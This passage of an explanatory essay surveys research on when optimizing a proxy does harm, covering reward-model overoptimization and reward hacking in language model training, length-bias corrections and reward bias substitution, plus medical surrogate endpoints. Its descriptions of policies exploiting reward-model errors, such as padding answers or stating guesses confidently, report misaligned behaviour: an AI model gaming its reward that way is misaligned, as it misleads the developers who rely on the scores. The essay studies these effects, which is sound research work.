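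One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n rose from 1 to 30,000, the proxy score of the winning answer increased from −0.19 to 0.95. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment shows only how optimization affects agreement with that model.

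Averages over many questions follow a much smoother pattern. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the later losses, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

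The formulas also imply a distance at which all the gains are gone. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to 0 at d = α/β, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to 0 when log d = α/β. Adding 1 to log d multiplies d by e, so the score returns to 0 at about 2.72 times the peak distance.

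The table shows the percentage of the peak gain that remains at each distance. These percentages are the same for any positive α and β.

| Distance as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

KL divergence is the square of d, so performance falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

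Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and later fall, but they do not report any run ending below its starting score. Their formula for best-of-n makes such a large drop hard to produce. At n = 60,000 the KL divergence is about 10, so a curve could return to its starting score by then only if it peaked at a divergence of 2.5 or less, or about n = 32. The formulas predict unlimited losses if optimization continues forever, but this is an extrapolation, and the reinforcement learning formula already fails at the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

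Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, which can keep a run from losing its gains. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on new comparisons during training. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, k rounds would multiply the peak gain, the distance to the peak and the distance to the point of return by k.

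"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for such answers are unreliable. If the proxy's errors were ordinary random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

### Curves with other shapes

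Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make answer quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the ones it scores highest never lowers quality.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways quality can change as best-of-n and similar methods optimize more strongly. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the second pattern reward hacking and the third reward grokking. When quality falls throughout, any amount of optimization does active harm.

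One of their invented examples shows how a rise and fall can end in active harm. An answer's quality increases with its score up to about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The average quality of the chosen answer is proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

On a scale where the best possible answer has quality 1, a single answer averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 answers, returns to 0.19 with 156, and falls to 0.03 with 1,000. Using between 13 and 156 answers loses some of the gain, and using more than 156 is worse than taking the model's first answer. In this example, quality returns to its starting level at about 1.6 times the distance at which it peaks, so the factor of two in Gao and colleagues' formula is not a general law.

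As best-of-n draws more samples, quality can rise, fall and then rise again. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if its score falls between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Then best-of-n gives an acceptable answer 49% of the time at n = 1, 93% at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. This contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, which states that the curve can change direction at most once, whatever the relationship between score and quality. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that condition, a fall in quality doesn't prove that the best result has passed, and quality that has recovered may fall again.

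The first step is easier to predict. With each answer's score expressed as a percentile between 0 and 1, keeping the higher-scoring of two answers to a prompt changes average quality by twice the covariance between percentile and quality among the starting model's answers to that prompt. The first step therefore helps if the two correlate positively and does harm if they correlate negatively.

Khalaf and colleagues found both results with trained reward models. They used one reward model as the true judge and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its choices. In half of the training sets, they introduced random errors into 25% of the labels. They applied each proxy to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some cases the true score rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels and less training data. In others it fell from the start of best-of-n, so the best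 policy was to leave the model unchanged. This is clear evidence of active harm by the judge's standard, but the proxies were very small and some were trained on deliberately corrupted labels.

### The correlation at the start of training

Correlation plays the same role in a common form of training, in which developers collect a model's attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, January 2026) proves that if success means achieving the true goal, exact imitation cannot make the model worse. If success means passing a proxy test, whether the model gets worse depends on how the proxy and the goal correlate across the actions the starting model might take.

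The advantage of an action is how much it raises the chance of success above the policy's average. Russo proves that, at any decision,

gain using the proxy / gain using the true goal = (variation under the proxy / variation under the goal) × correlation

Variation is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the proxy and under the true goal, with each action weighted by how often the starting policy takes it. Variation is never negative, so the sign of the correlation determines whether the update helps or harms.

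For example, suppose a model gives three kinds of answer equally often, and two judges approve them at different rates.

| Kind of answer | Acceptable to the user | Approved by judge A | Approved by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Plain | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Confused | 40% | 30% | 50% |

At the start, users find 60% of answers acceptable. Training on the answers that users accept raises this to 64.4%, and so does training on the answers that judge A approves. Judge A's correlation with the goal is only 0.5, but its approval rates vary twice as much, relative to their mean, as users' acceptance rates do, which makes up for the weaker correlation. Judge B's correlation is −0.5, and a single update on that judge's choices does active harm, lowering acceptability to 55.6%.

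A stricter test for success can also turn a proxy's correlation with the goal from positive to negative. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options. One pays 0.9 on average with little variation, while the other 99 average 0.5 but swing between very high and very low payoffs. Defining success as a fairly high payoff favors the reliable option and works better than using the payoffs themselves. If the threshold for success is too high, only the volatile options are likely to exceed it, and the update does active harm by making the policy worse than before. The harm is tiny here because the starting policy averages 0.504 and no option averages less than 0.5.

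The correlation between the proxy and the goal under the starting policy determines only how the first update affects quality. Later updates depend on the correlation among the current policy's answers, which may have changed. When that correlation turns negative, quality begins to fall from the level it has reached, so a model with a negative correlation late in training can still be much better than it was at the start.

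Russo's result also assumes that training reproduces the successful behaviour exactly. Real training can instead teach the model to pad its answers, so a positive correlation in the starting model's output does not rule out causal Goodhart.

### Errors that slow training and errors that help

A reward model can score many answers wrongly with little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by how they change the rise in true reward under policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO.

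In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a weight that determines its probability. The weight grows at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. A likely answer with an above-average score can therefore gain weight faster than a rarer answer with a higher score.

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%. A mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%. The other 79 answers score −1 and have a probability of 1% each. The average score is −0.62, so the weight of the best answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016. The weight of the mediocre answer grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, which is almost 18 times as fast. The best answer therefore becomes less likely at first. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average is close to 0.8, and the best answer's weight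 grows very slowly because both its probability and its advantage over the average are small. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at this point for arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1, the best answer is the only one with an above-average score. Training then moves towards it straight away, so the mistake speeds up learning.

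| Error in the proxy | Effect | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can favour the poor answer permanently |
| A poor answer that is likelier than the best scores above average but below the best | Harmful | Training can stall at the poor answer |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | Usually benign | The answer does not attract probability |
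| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign | Its low probability gives it almost no influence |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best gets a low score | Beneficial | Training does not stall at the mediocre answer |

Shang and colleagues compare each proxy with training on the true reward, so they count an error as harmful even if it only slows the model's improvement. Training that stalls at the mediocre answer still raises the true score from −0.62 to about 0.8. A stall at a poor answer can leave the model worse than it started if that answer scores below the starting model's average and the developers stop training before the policy escapes.

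More training can also make a harmless error harmful. The proof that rare answers don't matter covers training of a fixed length, and the maximum probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as that length increases. This fits the rise and fall in the 2022 experiment, where the proxy was a good guide early in training but became unreliable later.

Shang and colleagues' proofs assume a single prompt, a simple type of policy, exactly calculated training steps and no KL penalty. Real training estimates each step from samples and uses one network for all prompts. They also tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for a response meeting two conditions, such as starting with a verb. When the model already met one condition much more often than the other, giving half marks for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding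 only responses that met both could teach it both. In some other cases, half marks worked quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A model that learns only the easier condition misses a possible gain, but this result gives no evidence that it became worse at the harder one.

### What "catastrophic Goodhart" means

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses its title term for a policy that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Although the name suggests severe damage, if the model is just as useful as before, training has failed to improve it but has not harmed it.

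"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the proxy as the true value of an answer plus an error, and shows that a KL penalty does not guarantee a good result if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose one answer in a million scores above 1,000 purely by mistake. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If one answer in ten billion scores above 100,000, a policy can gain as much by giving such answers once in 10,000 times. The KL divergence is then about 0.001, and 99.99% of the policy's answers come from the same distribution as before. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

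By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of the best policy's answers rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens if large errors are sufficiently rare and independent of the true value, and if that value has no upper limit.

A reader had already objected to the name in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into the paper. The reader wrote that a result as bad as no optimization "isn't very bad", and worried that an AI company might take it as proof that optimization does no harm. According to the reply, the name echoes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on a second task loses all its ability at the first and drops to about the level of chance, not far below it. The person replying added that, under the post's assumptions, the true value cannot end up below its starting level because the error is independent of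 the true value.

The same reply gives another reason for using the word. If developers rely on this training to make a model safe, and the model ends up no better than it started, the training has failed and using the model may be dangerous. Failing to improve the model would then have a serious consequence, but this is still different from training that makes the model more dangerous than it was.

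Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate it. Without independence, optimization can push the true value below its starting level, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong class.

Even with heavy-tailed errors, many policies earn a high reward, and training may not find the catastrophic one. Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to find it when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, but this leaves less of the permitted divergence for improving ordinary answers. The policy's quality then falls back towards its starting level.

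Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models. When a language model wrote 16,000 short texts, the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score, but the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

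## Can anyone know beforehand whether pushing a proxy will do damage?

The correlation between a proxy and a goal is a poor guide to what will happen to the goal when someone raises the proxy. The results of earlier attempts to raise the proxy are a better guide, and medical researchers have a standard method for using them.

### Trial-level surrogacy

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two ways in which a marker can predict survival. At the patient level, people with a better marker live longer. At the trial level, drugs that improve the marker more also improve survival more. Researchers can check the patient-level relationship in any group of patients, but checking the trial-level one requires several randomized trials that measured both the marker and survival. They usually report the trial-level relationship as R², the share of the variation in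 drugs' effects on survival that is explained by their effects on the marker.

A marker that predicts how individual patients will do can fail to predict how well a drug works. In some people who take drugs for breast cancer before surgery, no invasive cancer remains by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these people relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But how much a drug raised the share of patients with no invasive cancer left barely predicted how much it reduced relapses and deaths (R² = 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

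Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, worked much better as a proxy in trials of drugs that target HER2, a protein on some breast tumours. In 8 trials with 21,480 patients, R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), although this figure leaves out one outlying trial. Using this marker could roughly halve the length of a trial, because it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

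Side effects and common causes can both make a marker fail across trials, as they did with the heart drugs. A marker can also fail because doctors see it and act on it, which Buyse and colleagues think is arguably a more important reason. Suppose 90% of patients with no remaining cancer survive, compared with 70% of those with remaining cancer, and a drug raises the share with no remaining cancer from 30% to 50%. The drug then raises overall survival from 76% to 80%. But if doctors give patients with remaining cancer a stronger treatment after surgery, and this raises their survival to 90% too, overall survival is 90% with or without the drug.

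This can also make a good marker stop working. In 10 older trials of advanced colorectal cancer, with 1,744 patients, R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98. At the time, doctors had few treatments to offer after the cancer progressed. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, R² was 0.46.

Buyse and colleagues add that past results may not apply to a drug that works in a new way. Even a perfect record for older cholesterol drugs could not have shown that torcetrapib would raise blood pressure.

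R² also doesn't measure the risk of harm. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes ways to estimate that risk directly, using the average effects in past trials as well as the correlation between them. Suppose past drugs improved a marker by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and saved 2 lives per hundred patients, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the two effects were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. A new drug that improves the marker by 10 points then has a 1% chance of increasing deaths. If it improves the marker by only 5 points, the chance is 61%, because past drugs with such small effects on the marker tended to increase deaths slightly. To keep the chance below 5%, regulators would have to require an improvement of at least 8.7 points.

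A weaker marker can be safer. If the correlation were only 0.3 but past drugs had saved 6 lives per hundred on average, a drug that improved the marker by 5 points would have a 0.3% chance of increasing deaths. The risk can also differ between groups of patients, so a marker that was safe in past trials may be dangerous in a trial with a different mix of patients.

### Checking survival for harm

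The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (August 2025) recommends that every randomized cancer trial measure survival to check whether the drug shortens lives, even when another endpoint is the main one. Before the trial starts, the company should choose a threshold for harm, such as a certain increase in the death rate, and plan to follow patients until there are enough deaths to rule out harm at that level. Large trials should also include earlier checks so that they can stop before too many people have taken a harmful drug.

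A trial must record many deaths before it can rule out harm. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival, and a company wants a 95% confidence interval that excludes a 20% increase in the death rate. With two groups of equal size, the trial would need about 460 deaths for an even chance of producing that interval and about 940 for an 80% chance.

A lung cancer trial that reported its final results in October 2026 would have met this standard. *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC* (Kret, 2026) reports that median disease-free survival was 58.7 months for patients who took pembrolizumab after surgery and 43.3 months for those on placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.18. That interval excludes a 20% increase in the death rate, which the duvelisib trial could not do. However, more than seven years after patients entered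 the lung cancer trial, it had not shown that pembrolizumab lengthens life.

When the FDA's draft guidance came out, the oncologist Bishal Gyawali asked whether the agency meant to treat survival as a measure of safety, where the aim is to avoid a worse result, or of efficacy, where the aim is a better one. His comment is reproduced in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*. A safety check can detect active harm, but a drug that merely fails to improve survival will pass it.

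According to the draft, survival can be hard to interpret. There may be too few deaths early in a trial, and for years in slow-growing cancers. Patients in the comparison group may also switch to the new drug, as many did in the duvelisib trial. A trial with no comparison group cannot show how the drug affects survival.

The guidance would not bind companies even if finalized, and it still seems to be a draft. FDA's *Guidance Documents Regarding Oncology and Hematologic Malignancies* listed it as a draft in early 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

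### Training reward models to ignore length

AI developers can try to correct a proxy before they optimize it. Reward models give credit for length because ordinary comparisons cannot separate it from quality. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, created comparisons that can. They used a language model to rewrite answers in two ways:

- Some rewrites kept the content but changed the length, by adding or removing filler and repetition.
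- Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

Kim and colleagues first used the rewrites to find pairs where length had decided a reward model's choice. They took about 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was longer. In 47% of the pairs, most of the rewrites that changed only length reversed the model's choice. For that 47%, they cut the winning answer to the length of the losing one and trained the reward model to prefer the answer that had originally lost. They also trained it to prefer original answers to equally long versions with worse content. No person judged the new pairs, so the method assumes that a reward model's choice reflects quality once the lengths match.

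The corrected reward model chose the better answer in 51% of pairs on a standard benchmark, compared with 49% before the correction and about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%. But when Kim and colleagues trained a policy on it with PPO, the policy's answers became much shorter and an automatic judge rated them higher. After an adjustment for length, its answers beat a larger model's 37% of the time, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model and 17% for the starting model.

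Kim and colleagues got the opposite result when they re-created ODIN, an earlier correction that splits the score into separate parts for quality and length. The policy trained with it wrote equally short answers but won only 12% of the time, which is worse than the starting model, so by the judge's standard this correction did active harm.

Yang and colleagues took a more general approach that does not require anyone to name length as the problem. Their reward model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. They train a second model to predict people's preferences from the other part, and adjust the representation to make those predictions fail. They aim to put whatever causes preferences in the scored part and everything else in the unscored part.

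It is not obvious why this should separate causes from correlates. If length helps predict preferences in the training data, keeping it in the part that determines the score can improve the predictions. A limit on how much information that part can hold provides some protection. In tests, CausalRM's scores hardly varied with length, and the stock phrase that had misled a standard reward model lowered CausalRM's accuracy by only 1.7 points. Yang and colleagues did not test whether CausalRM ignores other irrelevant features.

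Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward answers for addressing the question. They train a decoder to reconstruct a prompt from several answers to it. Padding and flattery vary from one answer to the next, so the decoder learns to rely on what the answers share. They then use how well the decoder recovers the prompt from a new answer as an extra signal in training the reward model. They acknowledge that a wrong answer can still be on topic and that a proper refusal of a dangerous request can look off topic.

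The table compares each corrected reward model with a standard one.

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Test on a policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 49% → 51% | After PPO training, length-adjusted win rate 19% → 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Maths 68% → 70%, dialogue 71% → 72% | After PPO training, maths accuracy 68% → 74% (starting model 67%) |
| Lu and colleagues | 83% → 87% | Best of eight answers only, length-adjusted win rate 48% → 50% |

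Lu and colleagues did not train a policy on their reward model, and choosing the best of eight answers cannot reveal causal Goodhart.

A reward model's accuracy can also fail to predict serious damage. Yang and colleagues compared their method with InfoRM, another method meant to filter out irrelevant information. InfoRM chose the better maths solution 66% of the time, only 2 points less often than the standard reward model. But the policy trained with InfoRM solved 48% of maths problems, down from 67% before training. Even training with the standard reward model, which slightly raised the policy's average accuracy, lowered it from 53% to 50% on the harder of two sets of problems.

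### When correcting one bias creates another

A correction can also do harm. In an experiment published in May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues saw accuracy fall under a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran the training four times at each penalty level.

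| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No change | No change |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and got open-ended questions wrong more often. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. The penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in when a user disagreed.

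Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length and confidence are connected because caveats take up space, so a penalty on length discourages caveats, and reward models tend to give credit for sounding confident. Suppose that, among the starting model's answers, length and confidence each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and have a correlation of −0.5. The reward gives 0.2 points for each unit of confidence, and the KL penalty has β = 1. The ideal policy then changes average confidence by

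0.2 − 0.5 × (credit for length)

and average length by the credit for length minus 0.1.

| Credit for each unit of length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

In the first row, the credit for confidence makes answers more confident, but the credit for length favours long, cautious answers, and the two effects cancel out. Removing the credit for length therefore raises confidence, even though the credit for confidence has not changed. Penalizing length raises confidence further.

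This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The model may have left out useful reasoning along with the caveats, or it may have learned to state guesses as facts. The experiment used one small model and a fixed penalty, so it does not show how often other corrections have this effect. Kim and colleagues shortened answers much more, and the judge preferred the shortened answers, but the researchers did not measure the trained policy's confidence or factual accuracy.

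### Why testing the reward model is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect the problem. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so every possible test score is identical, even for a tester who knows the true quality of each answer. But training leads to different results. In the first case, the correction succeeds cleanly. In the second, it succeeds but increases another bias. In the third, it replaces one bias with another and answers get no better. In the fourth, it makes answers worse without increasing any other bias.

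Developers can distinguish these cases by training one policy with the correction and one without it, then comparing the quality of their answers and other features such as confidence. This can rule out substitution only among the features they measure. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, though two of these results came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 showed better results from the policy but did not track the other biases, and 13 did not measure the effect on true reward.

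One of their retests shows that a correction can succeed on the wrong measure. The correction adjusted scores to remove the overall relationship with length, and it cut the average correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and best-of-n compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. On maths problems, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points.

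### Learning from people's responses

People's responses to a rule can reveal which features cause the outcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical university that finds that students' school grades and the car their parents drive to the open day both predict success. Good grades help students succeed, but the car only reflects other advantages.

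Suppose students' grades and the quality of their families' cars, measured on the same scale, have always been equal. A rule that gives each a weight of ½ predicts success as well as one that uses grades alone. Once the university announces the first rule, some families rent cars that are one unit better. Their children's predicted success rises by half a unit, but their actual success does not change. When the university refits its rule to the new data, the weight on cars falls to zero.

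Bechavod and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who regularly refits the rule in this way will learn the true weight of every feature that enough people change. When there are only a few updates, quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the error. The university also sees how well students do in absolute terms, so it would notice the mistake even if every family rented an equally good car. By contrast, when people compare answers with each other, padding them all equally doesn't affect the result.

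However, nobody can learn the effect of a feature that people leave alone. Suppose one feature adds 1 to success, another adds 2, and they are equally easy to change. If the initial rule puts more weight on the weaker feature, everyone improves that one. A common way of refitting would then give the stronger feature no weight, so nobody would ever try improving it. This does no harm compared with having no rule, but the larger gain is permanently missed.

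To avoid this, Bechavod and colleagues propose giving a large weight to features that nobody has changed yet. This guarantees that the decision-maker eventually learns about every feature, but some people will waste effort on useless ones. The proof assumes that each change is real and affects only one feature and the outcome. Cheating in an exam, for example, would not show whether knowledge of the subject matters.

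### Which costs each method can detect

The methods differ in which parts of the accounting sum they cover.

| Method | Effect through the proxy | Side effects | Displaced effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-level surrogacy | Part of a predicted total | Only if earlier drugs had similar ones | Only if earlier trials displaced similar treatment |
| Survival check | Part of a measured total | Included, if there are enough deaths | Included, if there are enough deaths |
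| Corrected reward models | Tries to remove credit for features that have none | Not measured | Not measured |
| Comparison of trained policies | Part of a measured total | Included, for the qualities tested | Included, for the qualities tested |
| Responses to a rule | Estimated for features people change | Assumed to be absent | Assumed to be absent |

The survival check and the comparison of trained policies can reveal harm even when its cause is unknown, but someone has to try the action first. A small trial or a short training run limits the damage, though it can miss harm that appears only later. Both methods also miss lost opportunities unless the comparison includes a better use of the same effort.

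Measuring only the total can also lead to the wrong explanation. Suppose students take evening jobs to pay for the rented cars and then do worse at university because they have less time to study. The refitted rule would give cars a negative weight. This would rightly discourage families from renting them, but it would also penalize a student who borrowed a better car for free and lost no study time.
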